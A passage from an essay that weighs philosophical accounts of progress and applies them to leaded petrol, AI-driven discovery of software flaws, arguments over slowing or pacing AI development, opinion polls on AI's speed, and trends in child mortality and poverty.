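Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who shares much of Kitcher's approach, doubts that discussion is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that people with unaccountable power often fail to see the wrongs they do, and that better arguments rarely change this. She relies instead on social movements that force others to reflect. On her view, parents in 1925 would have done better to organise than to wait to be invited to a discussion.

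Deciding which problems deserve a solution is harder. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, asks how anyone who measures progress by problems solved can tell the problems of the oppressed from those of their oppressors. A company that sells a poisonous additive, for example, has a problem when campaigners publish children's blood tests. Kitcher's requirement of mutual sympathy is supposed to deal with such cases, because a seller who sympathised with the children would stop regarding the blood tests as the problem. But this requirement already builds a good deal of morality into the rules of the conversation.

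### When a society stops learning

Jaeggi distinguishes two levels of problem. If months without rain leave a farming society short of food, the shortage is a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still builds no grain stores, it has a second-order problem, because something in its institutions or beliefs keeps it from responding sensibly. In her account, progress and regression happen at the second level. A society progresses when it gets better at recognising and correcting failures in how it solves problems, and regresses when it closes itself off from experience or unlearns what it knew.

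By this test, the regression with leaded petrol began after Midgley's discovery. For about forty years, American authorities relied largely on research funded by the lead industry and did little of their own that could have proved it wrong. Lead kept harming people, but the country did not learn from the harm. This began to change in the 1960s, when independent scientists showed how much lead people had added to the air and polar ice. Governments later set up agencies that could act on such results. The same instruments and agencies can catch other pollutants, so the benefits to society went beyond cleaner fuel.

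It is less clear whether the fuel itself could be regress on Jaeggi's view. She judges how a society changes, not the results, so Midgley's compound would be neither progress nor regress. Yet she also says that solving problems with technology is useless unless the solution fits with its effects on the rest of social life, which sounds like a judgment on results.

One way to reconcile these remarks is to call a capability regressive if it damages a society's ability to notice and correct its mistakes. A surveillance system that silences critics would qualify, however well it worked. Lead is a less clear case. It makes children worse at learning, and The Consilience Project asks what the loss of so much intelligence has done to people's capacity to understand problems together. But Jaeggi is mainly concerned with how institutions learn, and even a country full of clever people can fail to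 build grain stores.

Fuerstein doubts that anyone can identify learning from the process alone. People say that governments learned from leaded petrol because they already accept that lead is poisonous and that poisoning children is wrong. Supporters of Germany's far-right AfD also say they have learned from experience that immigration should be restricted. Fuerstein, like Jaeggi, thinks they are mistaken, but he would explain why by pointing to facts and values rather than to a defect in the form of their learning. Klement (2025), in *Functional Learning as an Ideology of Modern Society*, attributes the wide reach of Jaeggi's theory partly to its abstractness, but finds that the need to specify it limits its usefulness.

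Jaeggi can reply that we can often see blocked learning in the process itself, for example when officials suppress data or forbid a study. This reply applies to part of the history of lead, but it doesn't help with a dispute in which both sides publish their data and want different things.

### AI that finds software flaws

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an intruder can exploit, for example to read private files. AI systems can now search for these mistakes largely on their own. After a system finds one, somebody has to check the report, write a fix and persuade users to install it. Until then, anyone else who learns of the vulnerability can use it to attack.

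In November 2026 the technology site Clubic reported, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that the year's count had already passed 100,000, up from under 50,000 in 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. However, the flaws were in the programs before anyone recorded them, and attackers might have found some of them anyway.

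The figures for repairs differ greatly from one place to another. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed that many in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. Infosecurity Magazine reported far fewer fixes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Glasswing is a programme in which Anthropic gave selected organisations a powerful model to secure their software. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI had found, and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people who look after a program. About 4% of the 5,083 flaws were therefore marked as fixed. Some of the rest may be recent, and a ledger can lag behind the repairs.

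It is still unclear whether the benefits exceed the harms. A prevented attack leaves no record, so the benefit of a repair is much harder to count than the damage from an attack. The answer also depends on the comparison, as it did with ethanol. If criminals have similar AI tools whatever defenders do, defenders are better off searching for flaws. But the same search could leave people less safe than if nobody had such tools.

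By The Consilience Project's standard, whether finding flaws counts as progress depends on who finds them. When Microsoft finds and repairs a flaw in its own product, it does most of the work, though its customers still have to install the repair. An AI company that sends thousands of reports to maintainers, many of them volunteers, leaves most of the work to others, and users are at risk while they wait for repairs. Finding flaws this way would not yet be progress. It could become progress if the company supplied tested repairs or paid for them, even though the capability would be the same.

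Illich's watershed is easier to locate here than it was for cars. Suppose the maintainers of a program can repair 100 flaws a month. An AI that raises the number of good reports from 50 to 100 a month doubles the repairs. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds none, and the maintainers may manage only 80 because sorting the reports takes up so much of their time. More searching would then work against its own purpose by reducing the number of flaws repaired. The 4% in the ledger is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, which would require evidence that urgent repairs now take longer than before.

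On Kitcher's approach, the people to ask include the maintainers, the companies that use their code and patients whose hospital runs on it. They could plausibly agree to automated searching for flaws if reports come with fixes and stay secret until users are safe. An intruder would object that well-repaired software makes his work impossible, but the discussion requires participants to sympathise with one another, and someone who sympathised with the patients would withdraw that objection.

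Jaeggi would have reason to look at how people respond to the backlog of unrepaired flaws, which is a first-order problem. If it leads companies to fund maintainers, or programmers to adopt languages that rule out common mistakes, then the way people secure software has improved. If companies respond each year only by finding more flaws, while repairs fall further behind, learning is blocked. Figures from one autumn can't show which of these is happening. The same evidence could therefore support approving of what happened at Microsoft in October, demanding better terms for volunteers, or refusing to judge the capability until its institutions have had time to respond.

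### Whose standard is it?

Each of these tests ranks some ways of living above others, and critics of colonialism have good reason to be wary of such rankings. In *The End of Progress* (2016), the philosopher Amy Allen argued that even radical critics of European society often treat its present norms as the outcome of a long process of learning. They then have to regard people who live by other norms as having learned less. In *After progress*, Savransky and Lundy (2022) describe how colonial powers placed all societies on a single path of development, with non-European peoples at stages Europe had already left behind, so that conquest could be presented as help. Wilkinson quotes the political philosopher James Tully, who called talk of progress and development "the language of oppression for two-thirds of the world's people".

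Europeans' account of their own learning was also incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sociologist Aníbal Quijano pointed out that Europe was built with the unpaid labour of colonised people, their mining and farming techniques, and their silver and potatoes.

The history of leaded petrol could be told in the same way. A chart of the dates on which countries gave it up would put rich countries decades ahead and Algeria last, and a reader who saw only the chart would think the later countries were slow to learn. The chart would not show that the additive was an American invention, or that Western companies sold it abroad long after their own governments had turned against it. In 2010 the chemical company Innospec admitted to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it.

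Allen's remedy is unlearning, by which she means questioning one's inherited point of view until it has less influence on one's thinking. Jaeggi uses the same word for a society's loss of something it had understood, which she treats as a sign of regression. Unlearning in Allen's sense can count as learning in Jaeggi's, as when a government stops being certain that a product is safe.

Jaeggi replies that her account doesn't place societies on a single path with pioneers and stragglers. Medieval Europeans who lacked clean drinking water brewed beer, while Koreans made soup, and neither solution was a stage on the way to the other. A critic can compare Europe with its own past and say that it regressed into fascism, without ranking it against Korea. But Jaeggi also wants criteria that hold across contexts, because otherwise the judgment on fascism would be only a local opinion. People could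 then use those same criteria to compare societies. Fuerstein thinks the criteria are implicitly liberal, and suspects that the idea of progress requires some liberal commitments.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), accept such commitments openly. Their reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, is that without some standard nobody could call the abolition of slavery an improvement, or guide a society away from an injustice it has come to accept. They try to make the standard less dangerous by allowing that values are plural and that people err, and by treating the ability to reflect on and revise moral norms as the source of open-ended progress. Colonial officials abused the idea of progress, but that doesn't make every use of it an abuse, and critics need a standard of their own to condemn what the officials did. Allen can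 accept this. She objects to people's confidence that their own standard is the one history has vindicated, and declaring the standard open to revision does little about that confidence unless the people it ranks lowest can take part in revising it.

The charge that judgments of progress reflect European values matters more for some technologies than for others. Lead harms a child in Algiers just as it harms one in Detroit, and no tradition values the damage, so the judgment against leaded petrol depends very little on European values. The charge matters more when a dam built to light a city floods a valley that another people hold sacred, because they can fairly ask who chose electricity as the measure of progress.

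## How does the word "progress" work in arguments about the speed of AI?

The shortest argument against slowing down AI has two premises and a conclusion:

> 1. Progress is good, and nobody should impede it.
> 2. AI development is technological progress.
> 3. So nobody should impede AI development.

Few people write the argument out like this. More often, they say that someone is standing in the way of progress, and listeners supply the rest. Many people would accept both premises if they heard them separately, so it helps to ask whether "progress" means the same thing in each.

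### Trying each sense

If "progress" means capability growth, the first premise is that nobody should impede any growth in what people can do, and hardly anyone believes that. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its member states to develop germ weapons, even though such weapons would give them a new capability. Anyone who supports the treaty thinks governments should stop some capabilities from growing.

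If "progress" means improvement, the second premise needs evidence, and so far the evidence covers only particular uses. The Swedish screening trial is a good reason to think that AI helps radiologists find cancers, but it is still unclear whether AI that finds software flaws has made anyone safer. An overall verdict would have to cover every important use of AI, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

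| Sense of "progress" | First premise | Second premise | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability growth in both | False as a general rule | True | Yes |
| Improvement in both | Plausible | Needs evidence | Yes |
| Improvement in the first, capability growth in the second | Plausible | True | No |

The bottom row has the two most believable premises, and it is the only one in which they don't connect.

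A defender can repair the argument by giving up the claim that all progress is good. The repaired argument is that growth in capability has usually made life better, AI development is growth in capability, and so AI development will probably make life better. This version uses one sense of "progress" throughout. It depends on the record of past technology and on whether AI resembles that technology in the ways that matter, both of which people can investigate. Its conclusion is also weaker, because "probably" allows exceptions. Someone could accept it and still want to stop companies from releasing a model that helps amateurs make a virus.

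### From "good" to "the faster the better"

Even if AI development is an improvement, it doesn't follow that nobody should impede it. Building a hospital is good, but a fire inspector may be right to halt the work for a week. Nor does it follow that anyone should speed up AI development. A government that leaves AI companies alone isn't impeding them, but self-described accelerationists, who want technology to advance faster, often want more than that.

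To get from "good" to "the faster the better", an advocate needs a further premise about speed. An invented example shows why. Suppose a town is replacing jobs with machines. For every thousand jobs it automates in a year, customers save £30 million. The town can find new work for a thousand people a year, and every further thousand who lose their jobs cost it £50 million:

> 1,000 jobs a year: £30m − £0 = £30m
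>
> 2,000 jobs a year: £60m − £50m = £10m
>
> 3,000 jobs a year: £90m − £100m = −£10m

The same machines benefit the town most at the lowest of the three speeds and leave it worse off that year at the highest. An advocate of speed has to argue that AI's effects don't work like this, that development is still slower than people can adapt to, or that later gains will make up for a few bad years.

*We Should Slow Down* (2026) objects only to the argument's premise about speed. It predicts "an age of enormous technological progress packaged into an extremely short period of time", and warns that such rapid change could strain already fragile social infrastructure. It also argues that the companies building AI are driven by market competition and by the need to pay off their debts and so justify their valuations. A company in that position may well go faster than the public would choose. The paper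 can call AI "enormous technological progress" without weakening its case, because the town's machines were also progress.

"Fast" and "slow" also need a comparison. In an open letter of July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for the means to pace automated AI development, and people who reacted to it disagreed about which comparison to use. *The Pacing of the Frontier* remarks that the letter's opponents want AI to go fast, yet the future they picture, though very fast by historical standards, is "not all that fast". Suppose AI's capabilities now double every four months and would double every month once AI did the research itself. A rule that limited them to doubling every two months would slow AI down compared with what would otherwise have happened, but progress would still be twice as fast as it is today. Someone who opposes slowing down because he expects the present pace to continue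 might therefore be picturing a slower future than someone who supports it.

Someone who wants to reach a goal as early as possible can still have a reason to take each step more slowly. Rao's newsletter essay *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." The subtitle adapts the saying "slow is smooth and smooth is fast," which is used in military training to teach recruits that people who hurry fumble and finish later.

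Whether the saying is true depends on how often haste leads to mistakes and how much they cost. Say a team that rushes can release a new system every 10 weeks, but half its releases fail and each failure takes 15 weeks to put right. A careful team needs 14 weeks and fails one time in ten:

> Rushing: 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 17.5 weeks for each working system
>
> Taking care: 14 + 0.1 × 15 = 15.5 weeks

The careful team is faster. But if a failure took only two weeks to repair, the rushing team would finish in 11 weeks and the careful team in 14.2. So an accelerationist who thinks that serious AI failures would be slow to repair, or would provoke a long ban, can support a slower pace without changing their mind about whether progress is good. This reasoning won't persuade people who think the destination is bad, since they don't want to reach it sooner.

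### Enemies of progress

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, when the best AI models were far weaker than today's. He wrote it as a long series of statements of belief. It equates growth with progress and calls several ideas enemies, including sustainability, technology ethics and existential risk (the danger that something will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects).

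Equating growth with progress depends on an ambiguity in the word "progress." If progress means being able to do more, nobody would dispute that a growing economy makes progress, but then worrying about extinction doesn't make anyone an enemy of anything good. If progress means that things get better, anyone who says growth is always progress is assuming what people who worry about extinction doubt.

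Andreessen also gave reasons that don't depend on the word "progress". He cited technology's record of solving problems, such as darkness with electric light and epidemics with vaccines. He also argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and compared letting those people die to murder. Lives are the standard of value in that second argument, so an opponent can test it by estimating how many people would die because AI came later and how many more would die if developers took less care. If the second number is larger, the same standard favours slowing down.

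*Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* opens by conceding a good deal to the manifesto. It compares Andreessen's outlook to the theories of early economists, which were often right about the economies of their time but sometimes disastrously wrong about later ones, which had corporations, trade unions and depressions. It argues that simple optimism about technology is similarly out of date because technology has become so much more powerful over the last century. This is an objection to the repaired version of the basic argument. Even if every example supporting a rule is accurate, the rule may fail once a bad invention can ruin a continent instead of just a river.

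*The Enemies of Progress* applies the label to people as well as ideas. It says that anyone who believes "progress is a fundamental moral good" must also believe that some people are a fundamental moral evil. Its examples are the persecutors of Galileo, the campaigners against nuclear power, and the officials who delayed life-saving drugs. It also describes a "dangerous fringe" that wants to slow or stop AI research.

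The inference fails in either sense of "progress". Suppose a woman campaigned against a reactor in the 1970s because she expected it to leak. If progress means improvement, she favoured it and opposed the reactor because she thought it would make things worse. She may have been badly mistaken about reactors, but that doesn't make her an enemy of improvement. If progress means capability growth, she did oppose some of it, but it is far from obvious that progress in this sense is a fundamental moral good. A writer can make her an enemy of something good only by using "progress" to mean capability growth when describing what she opposed, and improvement when condemning her for it.

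The essay would still have a case without the word "progress", because its claims about what would have happened under other rules could be right whatever the word means. It argues that fear of nuclear power led to regulation that left the United States with fewer reactors and dirtier energy. It also argues that patients died waiting for drugs that regulators later approved, a toll that critics of regulation call the "invisible graveyard". It credits Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that got Covid vaccines to the public faster, with preventing hundreds of thousands of deaths.

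Some of the essay's examples are overstated. It says that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission banned new nuclear plants for 50 years, but the commission licensed two new reactors in Georgia in 2012, and both now produce power. The drug example leaves out the patients whom delay protected, and a fair count would include them along with those it harmed. In 1960 an American reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety, which spared the United States most of the birth defects the drug caused elsewhere.

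The essay relies on the word "progress" most when it moves from these cases to AI. It says "we all know from the historical precedent" that slowing AI research would kill hundreds of thousands of Americans, if not millions. Reactors and vaccines are precedents for AI only if slowing AI would have similar effects. Calling all three "progress" makes them sound alike before anyone has compared them. The essay is more persuasive when it names particular obstacles, such as the permits a company needs to build a power supply for its data centre. A reader can judge whether a permit prevents more harm than it causes without deciding who supports progress.

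### "We can't prevent progress"

Other people defend AI development by saying "we can't prevent progress". Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that they are treating every increase in information and tools as an improvement. Yet the wider debate is about whether acquiring particular information and tools would be good for society, so calling AI development "progress" assumes an answer to the question under discussion.

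Grace acknowledges that the phrase belongs to a narrower dispute about what is feasible, in which nobody has to prove that AI is good. But she objects that it implies that people who want to stop something will fail and are also backward for trying.

She finds the claim implausible in both senses of the word. In the ordinary sense, progress means things getting better, and people have been able to stop that since at least the Bronze Age, when invaders helped to bring down whole civilisations. AI would also prevent this kind of progress if it destroyed humanity. Progress can also mean growth in information and tools, and regulators routinely slow that kind when they regulate the development of medicines. It is harder to say how far anyone could restrain AI, because it is more profitable than most things governments have restrained and companies in many countries are working on it.

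One reply to Grace is that "you can't stop progress" is a stock phrase that people often say with a sigh. A shopkeeper who says it as a supermarket opens across the road means only that the change will happen, not that it is good. Grace's objection doesn't apply to that use, though it is much stronger against people who are enthusiastic about AI and want their listeners to share the feeling.

The claim that nobody can prevent progress is also hard to reconcile with the claim that progress has dangerous enemies, since enemies who can't stop it are harmless. *The Enemies of Progress* recognizes this problem and rejects the belief that advanced AI will simply arrive, arguing that this belief makes people lazy about research and complacent about government.

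Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue* describes a similar division between two movements, though it calls this description a massive oversimplification. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, tend to see progress as almost unstoppable. They think their best efforts might slow it a little and gain a decade or two in which to prevent human extinction. People in the progress movement tend to see it as fragile and in constant need of protection. So the people most worried about technology often think they can do the least to stop it. Whether progress is fragile or unstoppable doesn't determine whether it is good.

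### Reasons that don't need the word

The best-known objections to slowing AI in 2026 hardly depend on the word "progress". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. A person could agree with him and still believe that the world would be better off if nobody built advanced AI, just as someone can regret the invention of the atomic bomb but not want an enemy to have the only one. The argument is about who gets a capability first, and it would work equally well for one that everyone agreed was harmful.

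Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to pace AI development but rejects stopping it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes three reasons Amodei gave for thinking a pause undesirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and building it safely is possible. None of these reasons depends on an ambiguous use of the word "progress". Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, responds with factual claims. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal. The two disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe, so they would still disagree if they both stopped using the word "progress".

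Amodei's second reason leaves open whether AI is an improvement, because AI may have great harms as well as great benefits. People who call it "progress" often assume that it is. McGlynn (2026), in *AI and the Myth of the Machine*, uses the work of Lewis Mumford, a twentieth-century American critic of technology, to explain how people come to overlook the harms. Mumford described a "myth of the machine", the belief that better technology and better lives are inherently connected. People who hold this belief see the benefits as part of the technology itself and the harms as accidents caused by careless or malicious users. McGlynn compares this to theodicy, the branch of theology that tries to explain the existence of evil without blaming God.

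Discussions of AI can easily credit good results to the technology and blame bad ones on its users. Suppose a doctor uses an AI system to spot a tumour, and a newspaper reports that AI saved a life. When a fraudster uses one to imitate a daughter's voice and rob her father, the newspaper reports that a criminal misused AI. If every case is described this way, AI will look beneficial whatever its effects. It would be consistent to attribute both results to the technology, or both to the people who used it. Critics can make the opposite mistake by blaming AI for the fraud and crediting only the doctor for the diagnosis.

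McGlynn finds the assumption on both sides of the debate. At a conference in Washington in April 2025, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, described a belief common in San Francisco that machines able to improve themselves without human help are three to five years away. Schmidt said they might cause human extinction, but that people who avoid that will reach "this promised land of AI". McGlynn argues that optimists and pessimists disagree less about whether this future is desirable than about the chance of surviving to reach it. If that is right, many people who want to slow AI down have accepted that its success would be an improvement without examining what life would then be like.

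### Pausing as progress

Elmore and De Simone, who lead the campaign group PauseAI US, use their opponents' word, "progress", to argue for pausing AI. They begin with the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a fuselage panel in mid-air, and ask whether that felt like progress. They grant that the aircraft was new and its controls unusually complex, and that someone could call these forms of progress, but they say people want progress in aircraft to bring safety first. They then write of "real progress" and "true progress", and conclude that "Pausing AI is progress."

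This is a persuasive definition in Stevenson's sense. It keeps the approval that people feel for progress and redirects it from new models to a halt in building them. Elmore and De Simone are fairly open about it. They mention the rival definition, on which progress means moving quickly, and give a reason for preferring their own, so they come close to what Aberdein asks of someone who redefines a word in a serious argument. But their slogan can also travel without the explanation, and then it invites an argument with the same fault as the one it opposes:

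> Progress is good. Pausing AI is progress. So pausing AI is good.

If "progress" means improvement, the second line needs evidence that the harm a pause would prevent is greater than the benefit it would delay. If it means care and foresight in development, the second line may be true, but the first line is open to question, because people can be too careful, as a drug company would be if it spent fifty years testing a cure for malaria.

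Elmore and De Simone also ask, of a pause that kept civilisation safe from extinction, "What is this, if not progress?" Such a pause would prevent regress, since averting a disaster keeps things as they are without improving them. A household that locks out a burglar is no richer in the morning than it was the night before, though it is richer than it would have been with the door open. Preventing regress can matter more than any amount of progress, so supporters of a pause can describe it that way without weakening their case.

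They do claim that a pause would bring improvements, because people would use it for research, learning and reflection. In Dellsén's terms, the pause would promote improvement without constituting it. Their claim is a prediction about how governments and researchers would use the time, and it could be wrong, since they might spend the years lobbying over when the pause should end.

The rest of Elmore and De Simone's case doesn't depend on the word "progress". They cite surveys in which AI researchers saw a significant chance of human extinction, and argue that competition pushes companies to release systems before they understand them. They also describe a future in which AI does exactly what people want, so people leave it to write the laws and make the plans, until they are safe and perhaps happy but no longer decide anything. They count this as a loss, which implies that they value self-government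 as well as welfare. Someone who judges only by how well people feel might call the same future an improvement. Elmore and De Simone's conditions for resuming work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) reflect their broader standard. These include trustworthy institutions, plans for mass unemployment and broad consent, perhaps through a global referendum.

Elmore and De Simone accept that technology has done "incalculable good", but accuse their opponents of two errors. One is hindsight bias, the habit of looking back at the technologies that succeeded and expecting the next to succeed too. The other is the category error of lumping AI together with steam engines and smartphones.

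*The technology bucket error* also objects to lumping technologies together, but a commenter on the post disagrees. The commenter argues that someone who thinks lying is generally wrong groups all lies together and isn't confused for doing so. The commenter also thinks that AI could make people very wealthy and cure diseases, and that anyone who considers it an exception to technology's good record should explain why disaster is likely.

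The commenter is right that grouping AI with other technology is not a logical mistake. Everyone who makes predictions has to group new things with old ones, and the two sides disagree about which group is informative. But Elmore and De Simone offer a reason to treat AI as an exception. They argue that earlier tools had no goals of their own, while AI may soon have goals that conflict with ours and pursue them more effectively than we pursue ours. They think that nuclear weapons are a closer comparison than smartphones, and that the arrival of modern humans among the Neanderthals is closer still. The strength of the comparison depends on the evidence that AI systems will pursue such goals, so the two sides would have to examine that evidence next.

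### What "slowing AI progress" concedes

Most critics of fast AI development speak of slowing "AI progress", using the term as their opponents do instead of trying to claim the word "progress" for their own side. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an earlier post by Grace, lists common objections to slowing down, and the first is that "slowing AI progress is futile". Another is that faster AI progress may be safer, for example because capabilities would grow more smoothly, or because rapid growth now would leave less room for rapid growth later. Both sides of that dispute could replace "AI progress" with "growth in AI's capabilities" without changing their arguments.

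The phrase works the same way in the debate over pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls a pause a blunder because halting "AI progress" could mean resuming it later in a worse position. He is more sympathetic to pacing, which he describes as "flattening the curve" of AI progress, going faster when institutions can cope and slower when they can't. *Should we pace AI self-improvement* warns that slowing AI progress "should not be taken lightly". It then restates the July letter as three claims: companies are close to automating AI research, doing so would bring serious risks, and having the option to slow down is a good way to address them. A reader can assess all three claims without knowing whether the writer considers AI an improvement.

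So the concession is logically small. A doctor can want to slow the progress of a disease, and nobody takes the word as praise. But "AI progress" reads more like "progress" alone than "the progress of a disease" does, so a critic who asks to slow it invites the question of what she has against progress. If she asks to slow the growth of AI's capabilities, the natural reply is to ask which capabilities and why, which she presumably wants to discuss anyway. The plainer phrase also helps her opponents, because she then has to admit that some of the capabilities she wants to delay are useful.

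### What the polls say

Pollsters have described AI's speed in different ways, so opinion polls might show whether the wording changes what people think about it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a poll that describes AI as "developing", conducted by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. According to Ortutay and Sanders, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow".

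Two other organisations used "advancing", which is closer to "progress" because it suggests a forward direction. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said too quickly, 19% about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. In a YouGov (2026) poll from 29 May to 1 June, 22% thought the pace about right and 1% too slow, while majorities of Democrats (71%), independents (59%) and Republicans (66%) thought it too fast. When YouGov asked a similar question earlier in May, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast.

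If "advancing" made people approve, fewer of them should object to the speed when they hear it. The figures don't look like that. The share who object is almost the same in the Pew and AP-NORC polls. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, it is higher:

> 63 / (63 + 19 + 2) = 75%

AP-NORC's three shares add up to 99%, so almost everyone in that poll gave a definite answer, and 64% of them objected. But comparing this poll with Pew's can't isolate the effect of one word, because the two took place months apart, in a year when AI was often in the news. Also, people who would have told Pew they weren't sure may have told AP-NORC that the pace was about right, which would lower the share who object for reasons unrelated to the word "developing". To measure the effect of the wording, a pollster would have to ask a random half of a sample about "AI progress" and the other half about "AI development",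 in the same week and with the same answer choices.

The reasons a pollster includes in the answers may matter more than the word used for AI's growth. In a poll that Fox News reported, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development to manage potential risks to the United States, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Each option combines a speed with a reason for it. A voter who wants rapid development because it might cure her son's illness has no option that fits, and neither does one who thinks careful development is the best way to beat China. If the options had been rapid development to cure diseases and slow development to protect existing jobs, the result might have been quite different.

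The AP-NORC poll also casts doubt on the idea that people who want AI to slow down oppose progress. About half of the adults polled said it was extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation. Since 64% thought AI was developing too fast, at least about 14% of adults (64 + 50 − 100) must hold both views, and the true overlap is probably larger. These people want new technology but want AI to arrive more slowly. About 8 in 10 adults gave the same importance to keeping AI under human control, and nearly as many to protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night, and that his main worry was losing his job.

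## Does the record of past technology show that faster AI is good?

The repaired argument for AI doesn't depend on the word "progress". It rests on the past two centuries, in which technology has on the whole made lives longer and richer. Advocates of speed add that the sooner AI comes, the more people will be alive to benefit. The argument is a prediction about a new case based on past ones, so its conclusion could be false even if every claim about the past is true. Critics accept some of those claims. The Consilience Project concedes that few people would choose major surgery without anaesthetic and that nobody wants smallpox back.

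### Longer lives and less poverty

The clearest gain is in child survival. According to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), the death rate among children under five has fallen by 60% since 1990, though 4.9 million still died in 2024. Poor continents have shared in the longer trend. Our World in Data notes that child mortality was lower on average in Africa in 2018 than in Europe in 1950.

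Life expectancy is the average age that newborns would reach if death rates at every age stayed as they are now. Worldwide, it rose from 46.4 years in 1950 to 73.8 in 2026, according to the UN figures in StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026). Sources disagree about whether the world has made up the years it lost to Covid, but that loss is small compared with the 27-year gain. Daily Sabah's *Global life expectancy returns to pre-Covid levels, new research shows* cites the Global Burden of Disease study as showing a full recovery by 2023, while WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) finds the recovery incomplete.

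Extreme poverty has also fallen steeply. The World Bank currently sets the line at $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. Roughly 2.3 billion people lived below it in 1990, and a little over 800 million in 2025. The world's population grew by about half in that time, so the share of people in extreme poverty fell from more than four in ten to about one in ten.

### Disputes about the figures

The Consilience Project argues that believers in progress pick such figures from a far more ambiguous set. It points out that much of the rise in life expectancy comes from fewer deaths in infancy. For example, if two people in ten die at age 1 and the rest at 70, the average lifespan is (2 × 1 + 8 × 70) / 10 = 56.2 years. If the two children also live to 70, the average rises by almost 14 years, though no adult lives any longer. This corrects the belief that people in the past were old at forty. But it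 hardly weakens the case for technology, since saving children is one of the best things technology has helped people do.

The Project's doubts about the quality of the extra years are more serious. It reports that the average American over sixty takes fifteen prescription medicines a year, and that suicide among American children and teenagers has risen dramatically over two decades. Daily Sabah also reports more deaths among adolescents and young adults in North and South America, mainly from suicide, drugs and alcohol. So some groups have fared worse while the average rose. But most of the Project's evidence comes from rich countries, whereas most of the children who now survive live in poor ones. Older Americans may also take so many medicines because they are living with illnesses that used to kill people.

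On poverty, the Project objects that the World Bank's line is far too low. With a line of $6.85 a day, it finds almost no reduction in thirty years. That is right about the number of poor people but wrong about their share of the population. In 2024 the World Bank put about 3.5 billion people below this line, roughly as many as in 1990:

> 1990: 3.5 billion / 5.3 billion = 66%
>
> 2024: 3.5 billion / 8.1 billion = 43%

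This is a large improvement to someone who cares about a newborn's chance of escaping poverty, but no improvement to someone who wants as few people as possible to be poor. The same choice arises when the Project says that about as many people live in extreme poverty today as in 1800, because the world then had only about a billion people, so the same number was a much larger share of the population.

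The Project also objects to measuring poverty in dollars. People who grew their own food, grazed animals on common land and foraged in forests met many of their needs without money, so income estimates may make them look poorer than they were. Modern surveys try to value home-grown food, but nobody surveyed the world's households in 1800. The fall in poverty since 1990 is therefore much better established than the fall over two centuries. Neither objection affects the figures for child deaths, which are enough to support the claim that life has improved.

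### From past gains to the next invention

A good record can include, or be followed by, a terrible exception. If 99 inventions each bring a benefit of 1 and the hundredth does harm of 200, the total is −101, but anyone judging by the first 99 would have expected another benefit. Even a long run of successes is weak evidence about rare disasters. If each major invention had a 3% chance of ruining civilisation, a hundred in a row would still pass safely about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The weakness of this evidence hardly matters for a new kind of refrigerator, but it does matter for a technology that could ruin civilisation.

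Death rates also leave out the risk of future disasters, such as nuclear war. The great powers have not fought each other directly since the Second World War, but the Consilience Project stresses that their weapons have become much more destructive.

Other harms build up slowly. Builders valued asbestos because it resists fire, but the cancers it causes usually take decades to appear. The Project says asbestos still kills about 255,000 people a year. PFAS, a family of chemicals in non-stick pans and waterproof fabrics, barely break down in nature, and researchers have linked them to cancer and liver damage. The Project cites an estimate that removing one small subclass of them from the environment would cost seven thousand times the world's annual output, so in practice nobody will do it. Any verdict on the inventions of the past thirty years is therefore provisional. It could also prove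 too harsh, because benefits can come late too, as they did when factories took decades to reorganise their work around electric motors.

Technology also did not produce the gains alone. *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), from the UN group that compiles the estimates (UN IGME), credits the fall in child deaths to decades of investment in immunisation, health services, newborn care and nutrition. Immunisation requires vaccines, but it also requires people to keep them cold and carry them to villages. Countries that the World Bank classes as fragile or affected by conflict have a quarter of the world's births but half of its deaths of children under five. A child there is three times as likely to die before age five as a child elsewhere, although doctors everywhere can read about the same treatments.

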